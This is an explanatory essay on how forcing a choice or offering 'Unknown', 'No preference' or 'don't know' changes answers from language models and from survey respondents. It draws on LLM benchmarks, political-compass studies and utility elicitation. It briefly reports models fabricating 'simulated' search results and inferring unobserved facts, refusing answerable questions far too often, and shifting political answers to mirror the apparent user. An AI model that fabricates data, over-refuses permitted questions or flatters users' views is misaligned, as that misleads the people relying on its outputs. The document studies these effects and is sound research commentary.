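A schema sometimes blocks a model's request for more information. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a commercial system whose model had to look up companies or markets and then report in JSON. Without the schema, all seven models they tested used a search tool in every session. With the schema, the six open-weight models never used one, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini always did. Neither instructing the models to use a tool nor training them further made a difference.

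The cause was mechanical. The Qwen models, for example, begin a tool call with an angle bracket, which the decoder blocked because the JSON schema did not allow it. Each model had only five runs per condition, but the decoder would block the character in every run, however many there were.

With no search results, GPT-OSS-20B mostly returned reports with empty lists, while Qwen3.5-122B wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" as a buyer's background. Some replies set a field named "need_search" to true, which was about as close as the schema allowed to stating that the model couldn't answer yet. When Li and colleagues let the models search first and applied the schema afterwards, tool use returned to 100% and all the reports were still valid.

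Unlike an invented background, an empty list can still show a reader that something is missing. The required sentiment field in Usman's customer forms had no value that could show this, and a two-value enum doesn't have one either.

Developers sometimes explicitly ask models to invent values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells the model to fill required fields it can't extract with the schema's default value if there is one, and otherwise with the first value in the enum. Text fields get hash marks, and null is used only where the schema allows it. If a fact-checking schema listed "true" before "false" and had no default, a model following these rules would log "true" for every claim it couldn't judge.

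*ExtractBench*, a second benchmark, covers business documents and takes the opposite approach, instructing models to use null for anything the document doesn't contain. Identical schemas can therefore produce identical entries with different meanings, depending on a prompt that the log may not include. Under the first benchmark's convention, "true" can mean "no information", so interpreting a selection requires knowing the prompt as well as what the decoder blocked.

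### Adding "Unknown" to questions that have answers

Offering a way to decline also has drawbacks. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions from two datasets. Each question gave premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion was true or false. Half the conclusions were true and half were false, so "Unknown" was never correct. The models first answered with only "True" and "False" available, then with "Unknown" added to the prompt.

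With "Unknown" as a third option, average accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions. The worst case was GPT-5.4-nano on the harder dataset, where it abstained on 69.4% of questions and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. The same change hardly affected results on four-option questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. On a medical exam set, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 92.6%. Relabelling the answers to the logic questions as A, B and C made little difference, so the letters don't explain the contrast. The multiple-choice questions were mostly easier for these models, which may explain some of the contrast.

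Accuracy alone makes the option look worse than it was, because it counts an abstention as an error. Averaged over the three models and two datasets, the published figures work out as follows:

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" or "False" only | 79 | 21 | – |
| "Unknown" added | 60 | 6 | 35 |

(The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) With the option added, the models gave about 20 fewer correct verdicts and about 15 fewer wrong ones. Of the verdicts they still gave, 91% were correct, up from 79%.

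Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, this time without the "Unknown" option. The models got about 66% right. Since guessing would give 50%, the researchers conclude that the abstentions reflected a bias and not an inability to answer. The result is also consistent with the models being unable to answer most of these questions. If a model can solve a share k of them and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 0.66 when k is 0.32. Under this simple assumption, about a third of the abstentions were unnecessary, and the model could only guess at the other two thirds.

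The researchers used a separate program to extract a verdict from the reasoning models wrote before each "Unknown". It found the correct verdict in 40.6% of cases and a wrong one in 37.4%. Some models had evidently worked out the answer and then declined to give it, but a reader couldn't always have recovered the right answer from the reasoning.

When the researchers removed "Unknown", a solved question and a lucky guess both produced "True" and received the same mark. The design shows how many correct and incorrect verdicts come from forcing an answer, but not whether any particular verdict was an assertion or a guess. The models' explanations for abstaining don't help much either, because at least 94.6% of them described the question as unanswerable, although every question had an answer.

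In another test, the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it nearly as often. In one reply, the model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues take this as a sign that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. It could equally mean that a model will use any spare value to decline. In either case, an option's label doesn't determine how a model uses it, and a schema with a meaningless third value may not force a choice in practice.

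*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested the effect of adding "None of the above" to questions about what a picture showed. When the right answer was still listed, the new option drew one model, InternVL2.5-8B, away from some correct answers, lowering its accuracy on bird photographs from 61.4% to 55.7%. When the researchers removed the right answer, the models often failed to choose "None of the above" unless the remaining options were absurd. For example, they chose it nearly every time a question about a dog listed only options from unrelated subjects. The models were therefore less likely to decline when the wrong options were plausible, which is when a user most needs them to.

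The wording of the option has a smaller effect. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) tested models on questions with several correct answers, having them select answers until they picked a stop option. When that option was "I don't know" instead of "None of the above", three small models got 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points fewer questions exactly right and tended to select too many answers. The paper infers that models prefer giving a wrong answer to saying they don't know. A simpler explanation is that "I don't know" is an odd way to stop after selecting all the correct answers.

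### Scoring rules that reward guessing

A schema with an abstention option helps only if the model uses it when it should, and many models don't abstain when they should even in free text. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models of 2025 on 20 datasets and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the main focus of that training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem can't be solved without stating this in their answers. The newer models in the "Unknown" experiment made the opposite mistake, abstaining on questions that had answers. The same model can make both mistakes, since they occur on different kinds of question.

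Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the way developers train and grade models. They compare a model to a student in an exam that gives no credit for a blank answer. Such a student should always guess, and a model optimised for such exams will learn to do the same. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that two widely used tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, have no "I don't know" option. On a third, WildBench, graders can give partial credit for uncertainty, but the guidelines rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing small fabrications.

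The arithmetic behind the argument is short. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. Under ordinary accuracy scoring c is 0, so the expected score is p, and any guess with some chance of success beats abstaining. With a penalty, answering pays only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the grader should therefore set

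c = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and a threshold of 90% needs 9.

A model asked whether an odd number of people stood in Trafalgar Square can do no better than p = 0.5. Guessing earns half a point on average under accuracy scoring, nothing with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and minus one point with a penalty of 3. Abstaining earns zero, so it scores better than guessing under the last rule. Kalai and colleagues want the field's main benchmarks to adopt this kind of scoring, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else. The penalty can discourage guessing only if the model is able to abstain. Under a forced-choice schema it can't, so it has to guess even when guessing loses points on average.

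The same arithmetic applies to adding "Unknown" to the logic questions. Per 100 questions, the option removed 19.8 correct verdicts and about 14.8 wrong ones, so it broke even at a penalty of about 1.3 points per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 57%. The forced choice was therefore better for a trivia game with no penalty for wrong answers, while a fact-checker that would rather leave a claim unrated than publish a false verdict was better off with the option, even though the models overused it. These questions all had answers, and each unanswerable claim added would lower the break-even penalty, because any verdict on it would be an error that "Unknown" could prevent.

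## Experiments on opinion and preference questions with and without a way to decline

A researcher can check whether a forced answer to a factual question is right, but opinion questions have no answer key. Suppose a language model declines to say whether the rich pay too much tax, then picks "disagree" when the only options are "agree" and "disagree". The choice may reveal a political lean that doesn't show in the model's usual replies, or it may reflect only how the model reacts to that format.

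### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers give two coordinates, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier studies that gave language models this test. Ten used prompts designed to make the model pick exactly one of the four options.

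Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models from 2023, at first listing the four options without telling the models to choose one. They then tried four instructions of increasing force. The first told the model to answer only with the label. The second added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would lose their job if it didn't, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would also die.

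| Model | Valid answers when unforced | Response to the forcing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with all four |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most valid answers with the mildest |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with the two milder ones, stopped complying with the threats |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Same as Llama 2 13B |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 1 answer of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
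| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0% | At least 80.6% valid, rising with force |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Most valid answers with the mildest |
| GPT-4 (both versions) | 0% | Few or none |

Only the prompt forced a choice, so GPT-4 could keep responding without making one. A decoder that blocked every token except the answer options would have produced a full set of political coordinates for GPT-4 as well.

The researchers also read 100 of the invalid replies from the unforced test. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals. The model argued for both sides in 63 replies and for one side in 22. A single "no opinion" option would therefore have lost much of their content.

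Small changes in wording could change even a forced answer. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B v0.1 about each of the 62 statements in ten ways, for instance by replacing "your opinion" with "your view". Mistral contradicted itself on 14 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". GPT-3.5's coordinates ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. Each model's coordinates varied by more than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart, although every wording put both models in the left-libertarian quarter.

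Lastly, the researchers had the two models write about each statement in free text, such as a blog post. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when choosing from the list and mostly disagreed when writing. These prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the reversals come from the difference between picking a label and writing an argument, not from giving the model a way to decline.

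### Yes-saying and the choice of questionnaire

All 42 reversals went from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that the list of options encouraged the models to agree. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a hand classification of the test's statements, in which 36 lean right and 20 lean left. On the social scale, the split is 25 to 10. A respondent who has no political views but tends to agree will therefore score as somewhat right-wing and authoritarian.

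This imbalance can explain part of what looked like an ideological shift. Röttger and colleagues reported that both models became more libertarian when they wrote freely, and their percentages correspond to 20 of 26 reversals (77%) in that direction on the social scale. But 25 of the 35 social statements (about 71%) lean authoritarian, so a model that switched from "yes" to "no" on random statements would produce nearly the same result. On the economic scale, 11 of 16 reversals moved to the right, compared with about half expected from random switching, but 16 reversals are too few to conclude much.

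*LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues) found a similar pattern for Llama 3 in a much larger set of 156,240 responses from six models. Llama 3 tended to agree with the statements when it had to pick an option, but when it wrote freely, it disagreed, gave a neutral answer or declined to answer more often.

One remedy is to ask about each statement's opposite as well. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, and had GPT-4 write a reworded version and a politically opposite version of each. For the statements on one side of politics, they define bias as the share of replies that agree minus the share that disagree. The overall score is

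(bias towards right-wing statements − bias towards left-wing statements) / 2

and runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 towards both sides, so its overall score is 0. Neutral replies count in the total from which the shares are calculated, so a model that usually takes no side also scores close to 0.

Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 replies from eleven models, using 30 versions of the prompt for each statement. The models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left, though GPT-4 was close to the centre and none was extreme. The Political Compass statements made some models, notably GPT-3.5, look further left than the World Values Survey statements did. One version of the prompt, which asked for a number from 1 to 5 instead of free text, shifted the scores far more than other changes of wording, but in no consistent direction.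 That scale had a midpoint, so offering a neutral value doesn't by itself make a constrained answer match what the model would write.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed format as a consistent way to compare many models, while conceding that it misses the richness of open-ended answers. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on a range of tests. That agreement is limited support, because the tests all use abstract statements. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their answers on 48 real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but clustered around the centre on the referendums, and a model's position on one did not predict its direction on the other (a correlation of −0.25 across nine models).

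### Two stages: whether a model answers, then what it answers

A test that accepts only agreement or disagreement gives the same kind of score to a model that readily takes sides and a model that almost never does. A two-stage analysis separates them:

1. The researcher lets the model reply freely and sorts the replies into those that take a position and those that don't.
2. From all the replies, the researcher estimates how often the model declines and which statements it avoids.
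3. From only the replies that take a position, the researcher estimates which way the model leans.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that places respondents and questions on one scale. They asked six models how far they agreed with 105 political statements, 105 times each. Two were ordinary models, and the other four were versions the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative. A separate model then sorted the free-text replies into four degrees of agreement and "prefer not to answer".

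| Model | Share of replies that took no position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% |
| ChatGPT trained to be liberal | 0.42% |
| ChatGPT trained to be conservative | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% |
| Llama trained to be liberal | 3.54% |
| Llama trained to be conservative | 12.56% |

For declining, the probability that a model takes no position on statement i has the form

P(declines i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

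Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline. For each statement, βᵢ is the value of θ at which the model is equally likely to decline or answer, and αᵢ measures how sharply the statement separates models that decline from those that don't. For example, if αᵢ is 1 and θ is two units above βᵢ, the model declines 88% of the time.

Wachter and colleagues estimate a separate θ for the lean, using only the answered statements. They let the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" vary by statement, because strong agreement may take much more conviction on some topics than on others.

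Wachter and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is far less biased than earlier studies claimed. Their figures better support a narrower conclusion, that it seldom expresses a lean. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions and takes the left-wing side in a share s of those answers. If it had to answer everything, its total share of left-wing answers could lie anywhere between

a × s and a × s + (1 − a)

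ChatGPT answered only 7.45% of the time. Even if all those answers had been left-wing, the left-wing share could be anywhere from 7% to 100% if it were forced to answer every time. The declined questions may also differ from the answered ones, so it is a guess that the model would lean the same way on both. The trained liberal and conservative versions of ChatGPT both answered nearly everything, which shows that training can remove the reluctance but not which way the original model would have leaned without it.

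A model's willingness to answer can also depend on who is asking. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a political question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda scored answering and stance separately and counted a reply that took no position as a refusal. On abortion, GPT answered every kind of user and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, without adopting their views. An average of Claude's stated positions would therefore mostly reflect its answers to strongly conservative users and leave out its refusals to everyone else.

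The prompt's framing can also affect whether a model answers. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated survey experiments on how people's motives affect their opinions. Claude 3 Haiku failed to respond only when the prompt gave it a motive to favour one side, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to respond when the prompt gave no motive. If a researcher drops the missing answers, a comparison between these conditions may partly reflect which questions the models skipped.

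These experiments depend on sorting free replies correctly, which is difficult. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, found that small language models did this worse than a simple program that looks for the words of each option in the reply. Their questionnaire data included replies such as "1. sometimes", where "sometimes" was option 3. They put such replies in the same "none" class as refusals, so a high rate of "none" doesn't necessarily mean that a model was unwilling to answer. Word matching can also count a refusal as an answer. Going by their description of its rules, the program would probably file "I can never answer questions about myself" under "never or seldom".

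### Forced choices between two outcomes

Other experiments test which of two outcomes a model prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". From the replies they built a utility scale, which scores each outcome by how much the model prefers it.

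The method first turns repeated choices into percentages. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and then swapped the order of the outcomes. If a model picks outcome x nine times in ten when it comes first and seven times in ten when it comes second, it prefers x 80% of the time. They then treat each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and fit these numbers so that, for every pair,

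P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

comes as close as possible to the observed percentage. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A preference of 80% corresponds to a gap of about 0.84 standard deviations between the two means.

The procedure does not guarantee that one scale will fit, because a model might prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles were rarer in more capable models, falling below 1% in the largest, and that the scales predicted those models' choices better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The scales correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used to fit them.

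The best-known result concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

to GPT-4o's utilities for saving N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The ratio depends on the size of the gap in b relative to the slope a. If two countries have the same slope, a gap of 2.3a is enough for a ten-to-one exchange rate. When a is small, meaning that the number of lives has little effect on the choice, even a slight preference for one country produces a dramatic ratio.

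In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the lack of a neutral option had created the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for every pair of the same eleven countries and in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", it chose the midpoint for every pair.

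Mazeika and colleagues had answered part of this objection a month before Khan and colleagues published it. They noticed that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o, for example, picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently took the money when the amount rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50%, so the method records a tie. The averaged data also fitted a utility scale much better.

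That reply covers only ties that a model breaks by position. If a model is indifferent between two lives but always picks the one in the poorer country, or the one whose country name is more probable as text, swapping the order changes nothing and the method records a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the scales stayed much the same across seven languages, different wordings and different option labels. But every version of the prompt forced a choice, so a model that broke ties by content could have produced the same results.

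The objection is also incomplete, because Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life, while the exchange rates came from outcomes with varying numbers of lives. A model that needs a tie-breaker only when the numbers are equal should pick the larger number whenever they differ, and those choices would not produce an exchange rate of ten to one. Khan and colleagues showed that the ranking at equal numbers depends on the format, but they did not test whether GPT-4o would still save one person over several when it could choose "No preference".

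### What a neutral option keeps and removes

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested neutral options in 24 models by asking about preferences in two ways. The first asked the model to compare pairs of values in the abstract, drawn from a set of 16 that included truthfulness and privacy. The second presented 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which each action favoured some values over others. Each method produced a ranking of the values, and the researchers measured how well the two rankings matched. Some versions added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to the choices.

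| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral options allowed | Forced | Much better, for instance from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral options allowed | Neutral options allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

On the abstract questions, the models chose a neutral option between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The preferences they still expressed predicted their forced choices in the dilemmas better than those from the first forced version did. This suggests that the first version had mixed real preferences with arbitrary ones, and that the choices in the dilemmas weren't arbitrary, since nothing could have predicted them if they were.

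The result in the last row may reflect a shortage of usable answers rather than a lack of stable values in the models. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral replies from the rankings, and many models chose neutral options so often in the dilemmas that few other choices remained. A ranking built from so few choices is unreliable even if the preferences are real. A neutral reply also doesn't have to mean indifference, since "depends" is often a sensible answer to a question like whether truthfulness matters more than privacy.

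### The case for forcing an answer

If a model has learned to answer political questions with a polite disclaimer, a test that accepts disclaimers will mostly measure that habit. A disclaimer doesn't prove that the model is neutral. In Röttger and colleagues' sample, nearly all the replies said that the model could not express an opinion, yet 22% of the invalid replies argued for one side. Timoneda found that every system accommodated the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, even those that avoided taking sides on abortion, and concludes that political restraint is a policy rather than a missing ability.

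Forced answers can also contain information that is missing from abstentions. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, models beat chance when forced to answer logic questions they had first answered "Unknown". An opinion may likewise affect a forced choice even if the model would rather not state it.

Forced-choice items in personality tests are meant to stop people from rating themselves in whatever way sounds best, which models may also do. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared these items with ordinary rating scales on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forced-choice items distinguished the models better, and their results depended less on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. These properties are useful but don't show that the scores are accurate. For example, a model that always chose the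 first statement would give the same answers at any temperature, whatever the statements said.

The most practical argument for forced-choice tests is that some products also force a choice. If an employer's software makes a model pick one of two job applicants, a preference that appears only when the model has to choose still determines who gets an interview. A forced-choice test is the right one for that product, as long as it uses the same prompt and options. Its result describes the model in that product and may not hold elsewhere.

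### Telling a hidden lean from one that the format creates

Changing a question's format without changing its content should change a model's lean toward an answer if the format created that lean, but not if the lean existed before the test.

| Change to the test | If the lean is real | If the format creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | The model takes the same side | The side may change |
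| Reverse the statement's meaning | "Agree" becomes "disagree" | The model may agree with both versions |
| Swap the options or their labels | The choice follows the content | The choice may follow the position or letter |
| Add an opt-out | Any answers that remain lean the same way | The lean disappears or changes direction |
| Ask for a concrete decision | The forced answers help predict it | The forced answers don't predict it |

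No row is enough by itself. In the Swiss study, two models voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. A researcher who looked only at the progressive proposals would have mistaken this general tendency to vote against change for a stable conservative lean. A lean can also depend on who seems to be asking, as GPT's did on abortion, so a test should vary the apparent user too.

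By these standards, there is fairly good evidence that instruction-trained models lean left when responding to abstract political statements. In Faulborn and colleagues' data, the lean survived both rewording and reversal. Exact coordinates on the Political Compass have much less support, since changing one word can move them so far, and the referendum results are a reason not to use the lean to predict concrete decisions. The utility scales hold up when wording and labels change, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the scales and the models' behaviour.

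The opt-out is the hardest test to interpret. If a preference disappears when the model can decline, the format may have created it, but a model that avoids revealing a preference would also decline. GPT-4o's consistent "No preference" answers fit either explanation. Varying the amounts, as in the example of the car and the money, could help distinguish the two. A researcher could keep "No preference" on the list and ask GPT-4o to choose between saving one person from Japan and two, five or ten from the United States. If the country ranking only broke ties, the model should choose the larger group every time. If it chose the one person over five with a neutral option available, the lack of an opt-out could not explain that preference. Repeated "No preference" answers at five against one would be harder to interpret, because a model that valued every life equally would have a reason to save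 the five.

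## Survey studies on leaving out "don't know"

A person who answers "don't know" in a survey may have no view or may be withholding one. A language model's "no preference" is ambiguous in the same way. Survey researchers have studied this ambiguity in people's answers for decades, along with the reverse problem, in which people with no view pick "agree" or "disagree" because the questionnaire offers nothing else.

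### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers are of the second kind, which researchers now call non-attitudes. In a US election study, interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

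Two facts suggest that people had not simply changed their minds. The overall percentages hardly moved, and people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had drifted, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors.

Converse therefore proposed what he called a black-and-white model, in which some people hold a fixed view and everyone else picks at random each time. If a share s of people hold a fixed view, the share who take the same side twice is

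s + (1 − s)/2

If 65% of people repeat their answer, the share who have a view, s, is 0.30. Out of 20 people, 6 have a view and 14 guess, and 7 of the guessers repeat their answer by chance. So 7 of the 13 people who look consistent are guessing.

The model also predicts that anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second and third answers should be unrelated. Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, that this held almost perfectly for one question, on the government's role in electric power and housing, and roughly for the others. Critics who reanalysed the interviews blamed the questions instead, since a person with a steady view can agree with a vague statement one time and disagree the next. Smith concludes that there is probably a continuum from no view, through weak and shifting ones, to settled opinions. That seems more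 plausible than two sharply separate groups, and it means that a forced answer can be partly a guess.

### Opinions about laws that nobody knows

Questions on which nobody can have a view give more direct evidence of guessing. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed, and 33% took a side. According to a University of Cincinnati news item, *Vanity Fair* (2019), Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions". Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and 26% to 31% gave an opinion. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of Britons would evaluate policy issues that don't exist.

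Smith's review gives three explanations. Some people confuse the invented law with a real one, though this seems to be rare. Some work out a meaning from the name. Others have no idea what the question is about and pick an answer blindly to hide their ignorance.

Respondents often work out a meaning for an unfamiliar question, which makes their answers less random than Converse's model implies. Schuman and Presser asked about the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents apparently took it for a measure against inflation and supported it because they wanted lower inflation, so their answers are evidence of their attitude to inflation but not to the act. GPT-5.5 similarly inferred a customer's "frustrated" mood from a ticket's priority without having seen the phone call.

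Smith notes in *Educated Don't Knows* that people who didn't finish high school are typically two to three times as likely as college graduates to give no substantive answer to a survey question. On the obscure and invented laws, however, they were less likely than graduates to do so. This difference disappeared when the question ended with "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" Without that option, the less educated respondents had apparently felt more pressure to answer, or had been readier to read a meaning into the law's name.

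### How far the results move

For questions on real issues, researchers usually ask two random halves of a sample the same question but list "don't know" as an option for only one half. Schuman and Presser ran many such experiments, which they collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In a review, Smith estimated that listing the option typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a separate experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large US survey, listing it raised the share who couldn't place themselves on a liberal–conservative scale from 4.7% to 22.4%. Even the version without the option wasn't a strict forced choice, because interviewers generally recorded "don't know" if a respondent volunteered it.

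Offering "don't know" can change the reported level of support for a policy without changing the balance of opinion. Suppose 60% support a policy and 40% oppose it when "don't know" is not offered. If a fifth of each side chooses "don't know" when it is offered, support falls to 48%, below a majority, but the split among people who still give an opinion remains 60 to 40.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, measured both effects in an online experiment with 4,810 Americans. Everyone saw eight questions on policies such as the minimum wage and vaccine mandates, with the options "support" and "oppose" or their equivalents. A random half also saw a "don't know" option. Both halves could skip any question.

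| | "Don't know" left out | "Don't know" offered |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without a substantive answer | 0.05% | 15% |
| Average support, counting everyone | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Least informed respondents who would keep the estate tax, among those with an opinion | About half | 39% |

On the estate tax, 38.5% of respondents chose the option, more than chose either side, and between 6% and 20% chose it on the other issues. The balance among people with an opinion moved much less, shifting an average of about one point away from an even split across the eight questions, which could easily be chance. The largest shift was three points, on vaccine mandates.

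A small shift in the balance doesn't show that few people were guessing. If a share g of respondents toss a coin and the rest support a policy at a rate s, the measured support is

(1 − g)s + g/2

If s is 60% and g is 15%, the result is 58.5%. Coin tosses would make up 15% of the answers but move the balance by only 1.5 points.

The effect is easier to see in groups where more people guess. Elkjær and Wlezien also asked five factual questions about politics, and 18% of respondents got at most one right. Among them, offering "don't know" moved the balance by 10 points on the estate tax, 7.2 on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill. The balance among the best-informed respondents barely changed on these issues. On infrastructure and abortion, offering the option also reversed which of the two groups appeared more supportive. But on three of the eight issues, the least informed didn't move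 as predicted.

Random guessing probably doesn't explain all of the estate tax result. For guessing alone to move a group from 39% to about 49%, roughly nine in ten of its members would have to pick between the two answers at random. The estimate has a wide margin of error, so part of the shift may be sampling error. Some respondents may also have relied on whatever the question brought to mind, as respondents did with the Monetary Control Act.

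### The case for leaving it out

Many survey organisations don't offer "don't know" on opinion questions, largely because of work by the psychologist Jon Krosnick. He argues that answering takes effort, because a respondent has to understand the question, recall what they know, form a judgement and match it to an option. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) describes how people shorten or skip these steps and settle for an answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. "Don't know" is an easy way to do this, so offering it may lose opinions that people hold and could have reported with a little more thought.

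Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the effect of offering a "no opinion" option in nine experiments across three household surveys. The option was most attractive to people with the least education, to those who put little effort into the survey, and to people answering questions late in the interview. The last result is the most informative, because people don't know less about politics at the end of an interview, but they may well be more tired. Leaving the option out should have made answers less consistent over time if it added many random ones, but it didn't.

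"Don't know" can also hide an answer that a person would rather not give. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky's finding that the option let people avoid voicing socially unacceptable views on racial integration. *Silent Identities*, a study of "not sure" answers to questions about respondents themselves, suggests that some people who answer "not sure" when asked whether they own a gun do own one and don't want a survey to record it. Smith's review lists shyness, politeness and a wish to finish quickly as other reasons for answering "don't know".

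Even a sincere "don't know" can mean either that the respondent has no opinion or that they are undecided. In the 1956 election study, respondents could say either that they had no opinion or that they were unsure and it depended. About 60% of those who didn't take a side had no opinion, and 34% were undecided between the two sides. A single "don't know" option would group people who have weighed both sides and can't choose with people who have never heard of the issue.

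Both theories predict that poorly informed people will choose "don't know" most often, so that finding can't settle the dispute. The theories differ in what they predict about the remaining answers. If the people who choose "don't know" have opinions but don't make the effort to report them, removing them shouldn't change the balance of the remaining answers or raise average confidence. If they would otherwise guess, the remaining answers should move away from an even split and average confidence should rise.

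In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, average confidence rose by 0.2 standard deviations overall and by 0.6 on the estate tax. The balance moved mainly among the least informed. Both theories therefore seem partly right. The "don't know" option removes guesses where people know little, but it probably also removes real opinions where they know more. That may be why Krosnick and colleagues saw no general gain in quality.

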